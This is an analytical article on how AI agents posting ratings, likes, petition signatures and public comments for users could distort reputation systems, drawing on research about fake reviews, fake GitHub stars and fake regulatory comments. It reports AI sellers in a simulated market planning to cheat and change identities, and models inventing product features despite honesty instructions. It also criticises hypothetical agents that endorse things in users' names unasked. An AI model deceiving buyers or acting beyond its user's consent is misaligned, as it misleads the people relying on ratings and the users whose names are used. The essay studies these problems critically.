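A language model rated the quality of the comments. A second model re-judged 3,306 of them and largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.85, but the two models may share biases. Three comments per agent is also a small sample, which would make any real relationship between quality and karma look weaker. Even so, if votes followed quality to any useful degree, the best and worst commenters should not have ended up with the same karma.

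Zerhoudi and colleagues offer an explanation, based on 1.3 million Moltbook posts from early 2026. Many of the agents fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out. The checklist included commenting, but upvoting was at first only general advice, which the agents mostly ignored until it became an explicit step. Downvotes came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit, a similar site for people, they usually make up 10–20% of all votes. This is the clearest measured lean towards approval among agents, though it may owe more to the instructions than to any general tendency of the models to approve. The result suggests that agents told to vote will do so whether or not they have anything to report. It doesn't show that an agent with nineteen days of emails about a deposit would rate unreliably, because Moltbook's agents had bought nothing and had no user to inform.

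It would help if every rating came from a real transaction, but open systems don't reliably ensure this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a set of public registries on three blockchains where accounts can rate AI agents before others decide whether to do business with them. Of more than 150,000 ratings, about 99% came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On one of the blockchains, 957 records labelled "miner-vouch" all have the value 1. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of the reviewers had received their first funds from a common source, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. One extra rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and about five cents, was enough to push a typical agent's score above 90 out of 100.

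Sellers can still cheat when ratings are accurate and based on actual purchases. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Buyers learned a product's true quality after paying, then gave a thumbs-up if it matched the advertisement and a thumbs-down if it didn't. Sellers earned $4 on a high-quality item sold honestly and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high-quality. When asked about their plans, all the sellers intended to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer reduce their future sales. About 63% planned to come back under a new name. Each run averaged 45.8 counterfeit sales.

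Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, $8 for a high-quality item, and sellers lost the deposit if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. That turned the $6 gain into a $2 loss, and counterfeit sales fell to 14.0. The exact numbers are unreliable because each condition had five runs and the results varied widely between them, but the drop is large. Honest reports from agent buyers are evidently not enough when the seller has no future business to protect, which was the original weakness of trade between strangers.

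Real buyers also don't learn a product's true quality automatically. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied simulated shops in which language models wrote the listings and the platform saw only complaints. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63–80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's reputation by

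*c* (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ*, about 0.075 in their setting, forgives the complaints that even honest sellers receive by mistake. With *λ* at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation, to make up for buyers' reluctance to question a trusted shop. Combined with a short prompt to reconsider whenever a seller's score fell, the penalty made the models invent much less.

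A rating scheme depends on misled buyers complaining. Suppose a listing falsely describes a jacket as fully waterproof. The buyer's agent can record that the parcel came two days late, but its only information about the waterproofing comes from the seller, so a review based on the listing would repeat the false claim. The agent may already have posted a four-star rating by the time the buyer wears the jacket in heavy rain and discovers that it leaks.

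## Likes, follows, recommendations and signatures

A fair review of a jacket has to come from someone who has worn it, but many other endorsements don't require experience. Someone who has never owned an electric car can honestly sign a petition for more charging points, and a person can like a band's latest post without having bought its album.

An endorsement that only expresses support still has to come from a real person who has no hidden stake and is counted only once. That person doesn't need first-hand experience or a verdict, but they do have to actually be in favour.

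Standing instructions work better for expressing support than for giving ratings. Users can't know what they will think of a hotel before they visit it, but they can decide in April to oppose a new bypass and have an agent sign a petition against it in October. The agent is then carrying out a decision the user has already made, but signing becomes a problem if the user hasn't made one.

| Endorsement | What people take it to mean | What an agent makes up if it acts unasked |
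|---|---|---|
| Like | This person saw the post and approved | The attention and the approval |
| Follow | This person wants to see what the account posts | A member of the audience |
| Petition signature | This person agrees with the demand and chose to be counted | The assent, and one name in the total |
| Professional recommendation | This person knows the colleague's work and thinks well of it | The opinion, and often the knowledge behind it |

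Recommending a colleague is closer to reviewing a hotel than to liking a post, because an employer who reads the recommendation assumes its author has seen the colleague at work.

### Three instructions to an agent

A user tells an agent to "keep my network warm" on a professional networking site. Each morning the agent likes twenty posts by the user's contacts and congratulates anyone with a new job. The user sees none of this. The user might have liked most of those posts anyway, but the agent's likes falsely suggest that the user read them. A former colleague who receives "Congratulations, well deserved!" will believe that the user noticed the new job, and may later thank the user, who won't know why.

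Politicians' offices send birthday cards that the politician never sees, and few recipients feel cheated because they know how such offices work, but they don't expect an old friend to do the same. Other people can also see the likes. If the agent likes a manager's post defending layoffs, the people who lost their jobs will see the user's name under it. An agent could help the user stay in touch just as well by showing them five pieces of news each morning and sending only the messages they pick.

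Suppose a colleague whom the user barely knows asks for a recommendation, and the user passes the request to the agent. The agent finds a dozen emails and four shared meetings, and writes a warm paragraph about a teammate with whom the user has "worked closely". The user reads and approves it. That would be enough for a like or a signature, which needs only the user's assent. But the user and the colleague never worked closely, so the recommendation is as misleading as if the agent had posted it without review, and the user now shares the blame.

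The emails may still be useful. If they show that the colleague corrected bad figures an hour before a deadline, the agent can remind the user, who may remember being grateful. "We overlapped on one project, and she caught a serious error at the last minute" is a modest recommendation, but the user could defend it if an employer called. People wrote inflated references long before AI, and employers discount them. But employers can't easily tell which references are inflated, so a candidate with an honest one from a manager of five years also loses out.

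Another user tells an agent to sign any petition that matches the user's views. The agent knows that the user cycles to work and gives money to a cycling charity, so it signs a petition for a protected cycle lane. One of the petition's other demands is that the council remove forty parking spaces, including the ones outside the user's mother's flat. People who share a cause often disagree about particular demands, so even an agent that usually guessed right would sometimes put the user's name to demands the user doesn't support.

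The ninety correct guesses cause a different problem. Most people who agree with a petition never sign it, so the number of names gives officials some idea of how many people cared enough to act. If agents sign for everyone who would agree, the total becomes something like an opinion poll of people who own agents, which could be worth knowing but isn't what a petition is meant to show.

The user who said "I'm against the bypass, sign anything that opposes it" is in a better position, provided the agent checks that each petition asks for nothing more. This resembles joining a campaign group, which lobbies for its members without consulting them about every letter. But the group writes as one organisation with 5,000 members, whereas signatures from 5,000 agents would look like 5,000 separate decisions to sign.

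California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, addresses a closely related question. It excludes AI agents from the "persons" who may take part in public meetings, rulemaking and similar proceedings. People may still use agents for their own participation if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person submitted something to a government agency. An agent that files two comments a year on subjects its user has chosen should be within the law, but one that files two hundred would probably exceed the permitted volume, even if the user agreed with every word.

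Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it created barriers to participation but did little about fraud. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) acknowledges that AI help may be especially valuable to people with disabilities, and it proposed the amendments that expressly protect a person's own use of AI.

### Manufactured stars on GitHub

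The best measurements of manufactured support come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share software projects, called repositories. Users can star a repository to show appreciation or to bookmark it, and the site displays its total number of stars.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the records of 326 million stars, given between July 2019 and December 2024, for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, in which each repository received stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. The search flagged 6.0 million stars.

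Some of these were on popular repositories that had probably never bought any, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the new stars. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

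Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is fake, so these remain suspicions. But when the team checked, 90% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most seem to have offered malware disguised as pirated software or game cheats. One repository, with at least 109 suspected fakes among its 111 stars, described itself as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency.

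Projects that weren't set up to trap users gained little from fake stars. A 1% rise in a repository's real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the following month. A 1% rise in suspected fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. These are correlations, and He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced project owner might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

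Their definition of a fake star includes stars that real programmers swap with one another or give in return for a gift, because such stars don't reflect appreciation, use or bookmarking. By the same standard, a star is fake if an agent gives it unasked from its user's own account. The two search patterns would probably miss it, since the account has years of ordinary activity and doesn't act in coordination with dozens of others. A 2024 US rule bans selling fake indicators of social media influence, but an agent that gives likes on its user's behalf isn't selling anything.

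### Comments filed in people's names

US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite the public to comment before adopting it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

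Both sides submitted fake comments. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign opposing it, which generated more than 8.5 million comments at roughly 50 cents each. The group's contractors hired companies that collect people's contact details for marketing, and these companies copied names and addresses they already held and said that the people had agreed to join the campaign. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

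Those marketing companies treated having someone's details as having that person's agreement. A petition-signing agent has far better evidence of what its user thinks, and the user did switch it on. But it still makes a similar leap when it uses what it knows about the user to add a signature the user never gave.

More recent campaigns have used companies that advertise AI. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through the platform CiviClick. Staff contacted 172 of the people named. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Five replies are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 were false. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule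 that his staff had written.

AI's role is unclear. The original *Los Angeles Times* report, reprinted by Government Technology, said an AI-powered platform had generated the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages but didn't use them in this campaign.

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area concerned gas water heaters. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI, and that the company sent at least 85 letters to the regional air regulator. According to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that wants an investigation, the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least 10 of the letters were sent in people's names without their consent. Anthony Clewis, one of the residents named,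 said his letter "was forged" and that he "never wrote" it.

People can also fake comments without sophisticated software. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed US rule on retirement accounts. According to Raw Story's summary, *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), the comments apparently came from five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the people named and found five cases in which they or their relatives denied submitting anything. Bloomberg also noted that form letters are proper if the people named on them have signed. The same presumably applies to letters written by an AI.

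### If likes are already reflexive

People often like posts without paying much attention. They like a cousin's holiday photographs after looking at only the first one, and congratulate colleagues by tapping a message the site suggests. If a person's like already means so little, it might seem that almost nothing is lost when an agent gives it instead.

An agent that likes every post is no less informative than a contact who does the same, since each adds one like to every post. GitHub stars were also a rough guide before anyone automated them. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use.

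But even a careless person can like only the posts they have time to see, while an agent can like every post. Suppose two people each post to 1,000 contacts, and without agents the better post would get 50 likes and the duller one 20. If 40 of the second author's contacts have agents that like everything, and none of the first author's do, the duller post ends up with about 59. A site that ranks posts by likes would then show the duller post to more people.

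A site could give less weight to accounts that like everything, and He and colleagues suggest a similar approach for GitHub stars. GitHub's ranking already filters well, since only 78 of the 18,617 suspect repositories appeared in the archived lists of its Trending page. Discounting likes would work less well against an agent that liked only posts its user would enjoy. The site may have shown those posts because it predicted the user would enjoy them, and the agent's likes would then confirm that prediction even though the user hadn't looked at the posts.

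The people who rely on these counts often can't apply such filters. He and colleagues cite reports that start-ups buy stars because investors check them, and that programmers fake their GitHub profiles to look better to employers. An employer comparing two applicants sees only that one has 40 stars and the other 400. If the extra stars came from the agents of the second applicant's friends, the first applicant is worse off, even if each star meant little to the friend in whose name it was given.

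For public comments, the law seems to support the view that little is at stake. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in government, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments they receive, and that a few substantive comments may be more useful than thousands of others. But they also say that high totals attract attention and can indicate how much support there is.

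Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the federal comment site, could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists use these totals, and some had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the site had posted about 165,000.

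It is harder to show that volume changes decisions. The Bay Area Air District voted in November 2026 to delay its water-heater rule by a year, but its *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) attributes the changes to concerns about cost and installation, which real residents may well have shared. In a sponsored article that Takemura quotes, Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick for the Los Angeles campaign, said that the agency's staff weren't used to receiving tens of thousands of emails, and that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". Klink had an obvious reason to boast, but the campaign had paid for volume, which suggests that it expected volume to help.

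## What agent-posted ratings do to an average score

A traveller comparing two hotels needs average scores that reflect what guests thought of each one. Volume alone can help a lobbying campaign, but extra ratings help the traveller only if they come from a fair cross-section of guests and add information the site didn't already have. The ratings people post now fall well short of this standard, so agents could improve on them without fully meeting it.

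### Who posts and who stays silent

Most customers have little reason to post ratings, because the benefit goes to other people. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) therefore treats evaluations as a public good, which people supply too little of when left to themselves. Customers also have a reason to wait before buying, since they can learn from other people's mistakes, but if everyone waits, there are no evaluations to learn from.

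The remedy Avery and his co-authors propose is a computerised market that pays people to try things early and report back. The payment doesn't depend on what people report, so they gain nothing by lying. The paper shows that an efficient scheme can guarantee any two of these properties but not all three: a balanced budget, the same price for everyone who takes the same action, and freedom to stay out. They expected software agents to do the bidding. In their most automated example, a market for bulletin board messages, people were left only with evaluating the messages, and an agent told to rate everything takes over that step too.

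The shortage of ratings matters more because the people who post aren't typical customers. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2019) describes a common pattern in more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, with many top scores, a few in the middle and some at the bottom, which looks like a letter J on a graph. How common the pattern is on a platform depends on how selective customers are about what they review.

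In one experiment, researchers asked every participant to review the same music CD, whose ratings on Amazon had the usual J shape. The participants' ratings formed a single peak instead, with a lower average. Only 3% gave the CD five stars and 7% gave it one. The researchers attributed the difference to two kinds of selection bias. People mostly buy music they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom review it. Agents that posted for every buyer could remove only the second bias, since people who never bought the CD would still have no rating to post.

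Dissatisfied eBay buyers often left no feedback. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive feedback and that a seller at the tenth percentile still had 98.21% (cited in *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020). Yet more transactions led to a dispute than to negative feedback. Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that nobody rated. That measure would stop working if agents guessed a rating whenever a customer would have left none, because the site could no longer see which transactions customers had chosen not to rate.

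### One hundred guests

Suppose 100 guests stay at a hotel and 70 of them leave satisfied. Only 10% of the satisfied guests post a rating, but 30% of the dissatisfied ones do, because they want to complain. The site receives 7 positive ratings and 9 negative ones, so it shows a score of 44% positive even though 70% of guests were satisfied. If the two posting rates were swapped, the score would be 88%.

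If every guest has an agent that posts for them and correctly judges their satisfaction nine times in ten, the agents post 63 positive ratings for satisfied guests and 3 for dissatisfied guests they have misjudged. The score is 66%, only four points below the true 70%.

A hotel also has a harder time choosing its reviewers when agents post for every guest. Suppose a rival satisfies only half of its 100 guests, but its receptionist asks the happy ones for a review, and 30% of them post. If 30% of the unhappy guests post too, 50% of the rival's reviews are positive, which beats the better hotel's 44%. If agents posted for all the guests, the receptionist's requests would make no difference.

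If the rival doesn't do this, guests' own ratings are still useful for comparing the hotels, even though the 44% is misleading. With the original posting rates, the rival gets 5 positive ratings and 15 negative ones, or 25%. Both scores are much too low, but the gap between them is 19 points, close to the true 20. Biased scores are enough for a traveller who only wants to choose the better hotel, if the bias is similar at both. In one model calibrated to eBay data, the chance of correctly judging a seller was above 95% after 25 transactions, even with biased ratings.

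Only 16 guests rated one hotel and only 20 rated the other. If these guests are a sample of everyone who might stay, chance alone would typically move the 19-point gap by about 16 points. With 100 agent ratings for each hotel, the gap is 16 points and chance would typically move it by about 7. The larger number of agent ratings therefore more than makes up for the agents' mistakes.

### When agents mistake unhappy guests for happy ones

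These agents were equally likely to misread satisfied and dissatisfied guests. Suppose instead that they recognise every satisfied guest but mistake 40% of the dissatisfied ones for satisfied. The better hotel gets 70 correct positive ratings and 12 mistaken ones, for a score of 82%. The rival gets 50 correct and 20 mistaken, for a score of 70%.

| Who posts | Better hotel (true 70%) | Rival (true 50%) | Gap |
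|---|---|---|---|
| Guests who choose to | 44% | 25% | 19 points |
| Agents for all, right nine times in ten | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Agents for all, misreading 40% of dissatisfied guests | 82% | 70% | 12 points |

In general, if a share *s* of guests is satisfied and agents misread a share *m* of the others, the visible score is

*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)

and every true gap shrinks to (1 − *m*) times its size. The worse hotel gains more because it has more dissatisfied guests to misread.

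The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The agents in the last row are right about 88 of the better hotel's 100 guests, compared with 90 in the row above. But the score they produce is off by 12 points instead of 4, because none of their mistakes cancel out, while most of those in the row above do.

Agents' mistakes will probably be lopsided. When Ryu and Yanaka tested language models on book ratings, the best one missed most of the scores that were unusual for the person who gave them. An unhappy guest who says nothing also leaves the same records as a happy one. A site could correct for a steady bias if it knew the size. With *m* at 0.4, it could subtract 0.4 from the 82% and divide by 0.6 to recover the true 70%. It could estimate *m* by asking the question directly to a random sample of guests whose agents had already posted. But it would have to know which ratings came from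 agents, and *m* might be higher at a hotel whose guests tend not to complain in writing.

These agents' ratings would be quite useful even without a correction. Chance would typically move their 12-point gap by about 6 points, so the gap is twice the noise, compared with 1.2 times for the guests who chose to post. This calculation assumes the agents make mistakes independently of one another, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

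### Errors that agents share

Averages are reliable because some people's errors are too high and others' too low, and the two largely cancel. They don't cancel if everyone makes the same mistake. The usual way to express this is to work out how many independent ratings would give an equally reliable average. If *n* ratings have errors with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, the answer is

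*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. When errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings has the variance of one rating divided by *n*. A correlation of *r* between errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With *r* at 0.3, 200 ratings carry about as much information as 200 / 60.7, or 3.3, independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | What 200 ratings are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
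|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a small correlation among agent ratings therefore makes their average much less precise. In the hotel example, 16 of the 100 guests posted for themselves. If those 16 ratings are independent, 100 agent ratings give a more precise average only when the correlation among them is below about 0.05. For a hotel with 1,000 guests and 160 human ratings, the limit is about 0.005. So the argument that agents help by supplying more ratings is strongest for places with few guests, where human ratings are scarcest. This comparison leaves out selection bias, which more human ratings wouldn't fix.

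Language models' errors are far more correlated than that on the questions researchers have tested. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone. Going from 5 copies to 40 made no real difference. Mixing in other companies' models helped, but errors still had a correlation of 0.40 across four model families, which made ten agents equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

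Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one model they could compare before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In a separate test, telling the agents to take different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44.

These models were small, and the questions concerned popular misconceptions, which the models may all have picked up from the same websites. But larger commercial models also make similar mistakes to one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the outcomes were probably in the training data, which would have made the models right together on those questions. More generally, Jo (2026) argues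 in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models can agree often just because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so how excessive their agreement looks depends on the baseline it is compared with.

Agents that rate a hotel should also differ more than agents that answer the same question, because each has its own user's records. One may have a complaint about the lift, and another a thank-you note to the receptionist. But agents that use the same model are likely to interpret those records in similar ways. If a widely used model treats a guest's silence as contentment, it will do so for every silent guest. This error distorts comparisons between hotels because it favours those whose unhappy guests keep quiet, whereas an error that raised every hotel's score equally would do little harm.

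If a few models wrote most of the ratings, sellers could exploit patterns in how those models rate. A hotel that discovered that one model gave an extra star after a friendly follow-up email would send that email to every guest. An update to the model could also change scores overnight, even if the hotels stayed the same. If the share of dissatisfied guests it misread as satisfied rose from 20% to 40%, the better hotel's score would rise from 76% to 82%.

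Using several models would help only modestly. Suppose the errors in two ratings have a correlation of 0.3 if the ratings come from the same model and 0.1 if they come from different models. Then 200 ratings split evenly between three models are about as informative as 5.9 independent ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a related result that Kleinberg and Raghavan proved for decision-makers. Even when a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker, it can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

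None of this applies to agents that only write up an opinion the user has stated. If 200 guests each choose their own rating, the average still reflects 200 people's judgments, even if the same model writes all their reviews.

### Scores that rise on their own

People also make rating errors that lean in one direction, and some of these are deliberate. Filippas and his co-authors studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts rated five stars rose from 33% to 85%.

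Ratings might have risen because the work improved, so the researchers compared the stars with employers' written reviews. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. Over six years, more than half of the rise in stars had no matching rise in how positive the written reviews were. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

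The platform also asked employers for private ratings, which neither the freelancer nor later employers could see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% gave them four stars or more in public. The opposite almost never happened. After ten months the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches, so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings started to rise immediately, although the written comments changed little. The employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that they gave higher ratings to avoid harming the freelancers' prospects. Leniency makes bad ratings rarer, so each one does more damage and people become even less willing to give one.

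Agents would probably not fix rating inflation, even though they have no awkward conversation to dread, because awkwardness was apparently not the main cause and a considerate user would probably want a considerate agent. Agents that learn from past ratings will also pick up the inflated scale. An agent that kept to a stricter scale would penalise whoever its user hired. On a platform with an average of 4.85, four stars for good work with no complaints lowers the freelancer's score. If every agent switched to the stricter scale at once, the stars would regain some meaning, but no single user benefits from switching first.

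Early ratings also influence later ones. *Social Influence Bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), found that one upvote makes the next 32% more likely, a result Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. The experiment ran for five months on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. The team randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an extra upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared, and left the rest alone. Good comments attract votes anyway, so random assignment was needed to isolate the effect of the extra vote. An artificial upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but it had no lasting effect on average because other users upvoted the comment to correct it.

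Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the extra votes led more people to vote, but the added voters didn't seem to be mainly those inclined to approve. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. According to MIT News, the effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. A later experiment, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), found a smaller rise of 11.02% for posts that received a random upvote.

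Voting on a comment takes less thought than rating a hotel, so the effect on hotels could well be smaller, but its direction is still worrying. An agent with a standing instruction can post two days after checkout, before most guests would get round to it, so agents would often supply a new hotel's first ratings. If they misread unhappy guests as happy, those ratings would be too high. In the experiment, people followed artificial approval but corrected artificial disapproval. Real guests would then be copying the agents, which would add to the distortion from agents that copy a hotel's existing average.

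### Effort and cheap accounts

Writing a review takes time, so readers can infer something about how much a guest cared from the fact that they wrote one. Someone who writes three paragraphs about a noisy lift two weeks after the trip must have minded it a good deal. Guests who thought the hotel was "fine" usually don't write a review, which is why few ratings fall in the middle of the scale. Agents would add those guests' ratings, but readers would no longer be able to tell them from the ratings of guests who cared. Readers couldn't judge by length either, since an agent can write three paragraphs as easily as one line.

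Agents may be able to reduce selection bias while still posting only ratings that users give themselves. An agent could ask its user for a number and one reason, and post nothing if the user ignores the question. Guests with moderate opinions would have much less work to do, though they would still have to answer. Some selection bias would remain because guests with strong opinions would still be more likely to reply, but the difference should be smaller when replying takes five seconds.

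Effort also protects sites against people with several accounts. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse a game in which strangers meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can see who cheated last time and punish them. When new names are free, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer.

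The usual defence against name changes is to treat newcomers badly until they have proved themselves, so honest newcomers suffer for what others did. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one. AI agents may pose the same problem as people, since most of the AI sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market also planned to change names.

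Websites that give less weight to new accounts make reviewers prove themselves first. A person who wanted 20 trusted accounts would have to spend months posting ordinary reviews from each. An agent could maintain all 20 at once, so the waiting period would do less to stop paid fake reviews or a single guest with a grudge, while inconveniencing honest newcomers as much as before.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. The first is an entry fee for each new name, which lets people trust newcomers straight away but shuts out those who can't afford it or would gain little from joining. The second is an identifier that an outside body issues only once to each person in each community, with encryption keeping it separate from the person's real name. On a review site, this would limit each person to one account however many agents they used, and a whistleblower or a hotel employee could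 stay anonymous. It wouldn't show whether the person had formed the opinions posted from the account.

### Rewarding honest ratings without knowing the truth

A site can't look up a hotel's correct rating, but it can compare ratings with one another. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards people for how well their reports predict other people's. Simply paying for agreement doesn't work. Avery and colleagues warned that it would encourage collusion and discourage people from stating unusual opinions. They suggested punishing everyone if agreement rose far above normal.

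Later versions give a rater credit for agreeing with someone about the same hotel, and subtract credit when the rater's verdict on one hotel matches that person's verdict on a different hotel. Suppose half of all hotels are good, and each honest guest judges a hotel correctly nine times in ten. Two guests then agree about the same hotel 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while their verdicts on different hotels match 50% of the time. Honest guests therefore score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average. Someone who gives every hotel five stars matches others equally often in both cases, so their average score is zero.

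The scheme fails when raters use the same model. Suppose two guests let one model rate hotels from their listings, and the model is right about only seven hotels in ten. The guests' ratings always match for the same hotel and match half the time for different hotels, so each guest scores 0.50. They outscore the honest guests with less accurate ratings and no effort. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a shared answer a "cheap signal" and proposes a fix.

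The site gets a rating of each hotel from the model, then compares guests' ratings only across hotels that the model rated the same. Two guests who copied the model give matching ratings whether they rated the same hotel or different hotels in the group, so they score zero. Honest guests still agree more often about the same hotel than about different ones, because they noticed things that the model's rating doesn't reflect. In this example, their score falls only from 0.32 to 0.27. The repaired scheme rewards the information people add to the model's rating, which is also what a traveller wants from a guest review.

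Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested whether the necessary conditions hold, using two sets of subjective judgements by people and five language models. After adjusting for the model's own answer, people's answers agreed with each other more than the models' answers did, as long as the site and the cheats used the same model. But separate answers from the models usually remained somewhat correlated. The scheme can therefore catch people who copy a model for some or all of their answers, but it can't reliably catch those who form an honest opinion and then decide when to replace it with the model's. Catching them might require many checks against known answers, which don't exist for hotel stays.

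Peer prediction can also evaluate the models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model tries to predict a second model's answer, with and without seeing a third model's answer. The third model's answer is useful if it improves the prediction.

For hotel ratings, the scheme would need people who each rate many hotels, including some of the same ones, but most guests rate only a few. A site would also have to guess which model their agents used. Honest guests with unusual tastes would earn less because they agree with other guests less often. For example, a heavy sleeper might never notice a noisy lift that bothers most guests, but other heavy sleepers would find that guest's ratings the most useful.

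The scheme wouldn't necessarily give a score of zero to a rating the agent inferred. An agent that found its user's message about the lift has information the site's model lacks, and if other guests also complained about the lift, the rating would earn credit. A high score would mean the rating contained evidence about the hotel, but the site still couldn't tell whether the guest agreed with it.

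## How common fake reviews are, what harm they do, and whether machine-written ones can be detected

Scoring ratings by comparing them with one another works only if enough raters are honest. In 2020, Amazon sellers could easily find people who would give a product five stars in exchange for getting it free. Those people bought the product from their own accounts and wrote the reviews themselves.

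### How sellers buy five stars

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups. Each had about 16,000 members, some of whom belonged to several groups, and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

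A seller would post a picture of a product, such as a garlic press, and an interested member would reply by private message. The seller then gave the member search terms that would lead to the product, rather than a link, which Amazon might notice. The member paid the full price, waited about ten days and posted a detailed five-star review, preferably with photographs. The seller then refunded the money through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Sellers accepted only people in the United States with an Amazon account and a history of reviews.

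Some sellers give buyers their money back only if they post a five-star review. These buyers are real people, and each posts once from a single account. They paid for the product, so Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase". They don't disclose the refund, and many haven't even opened the box.

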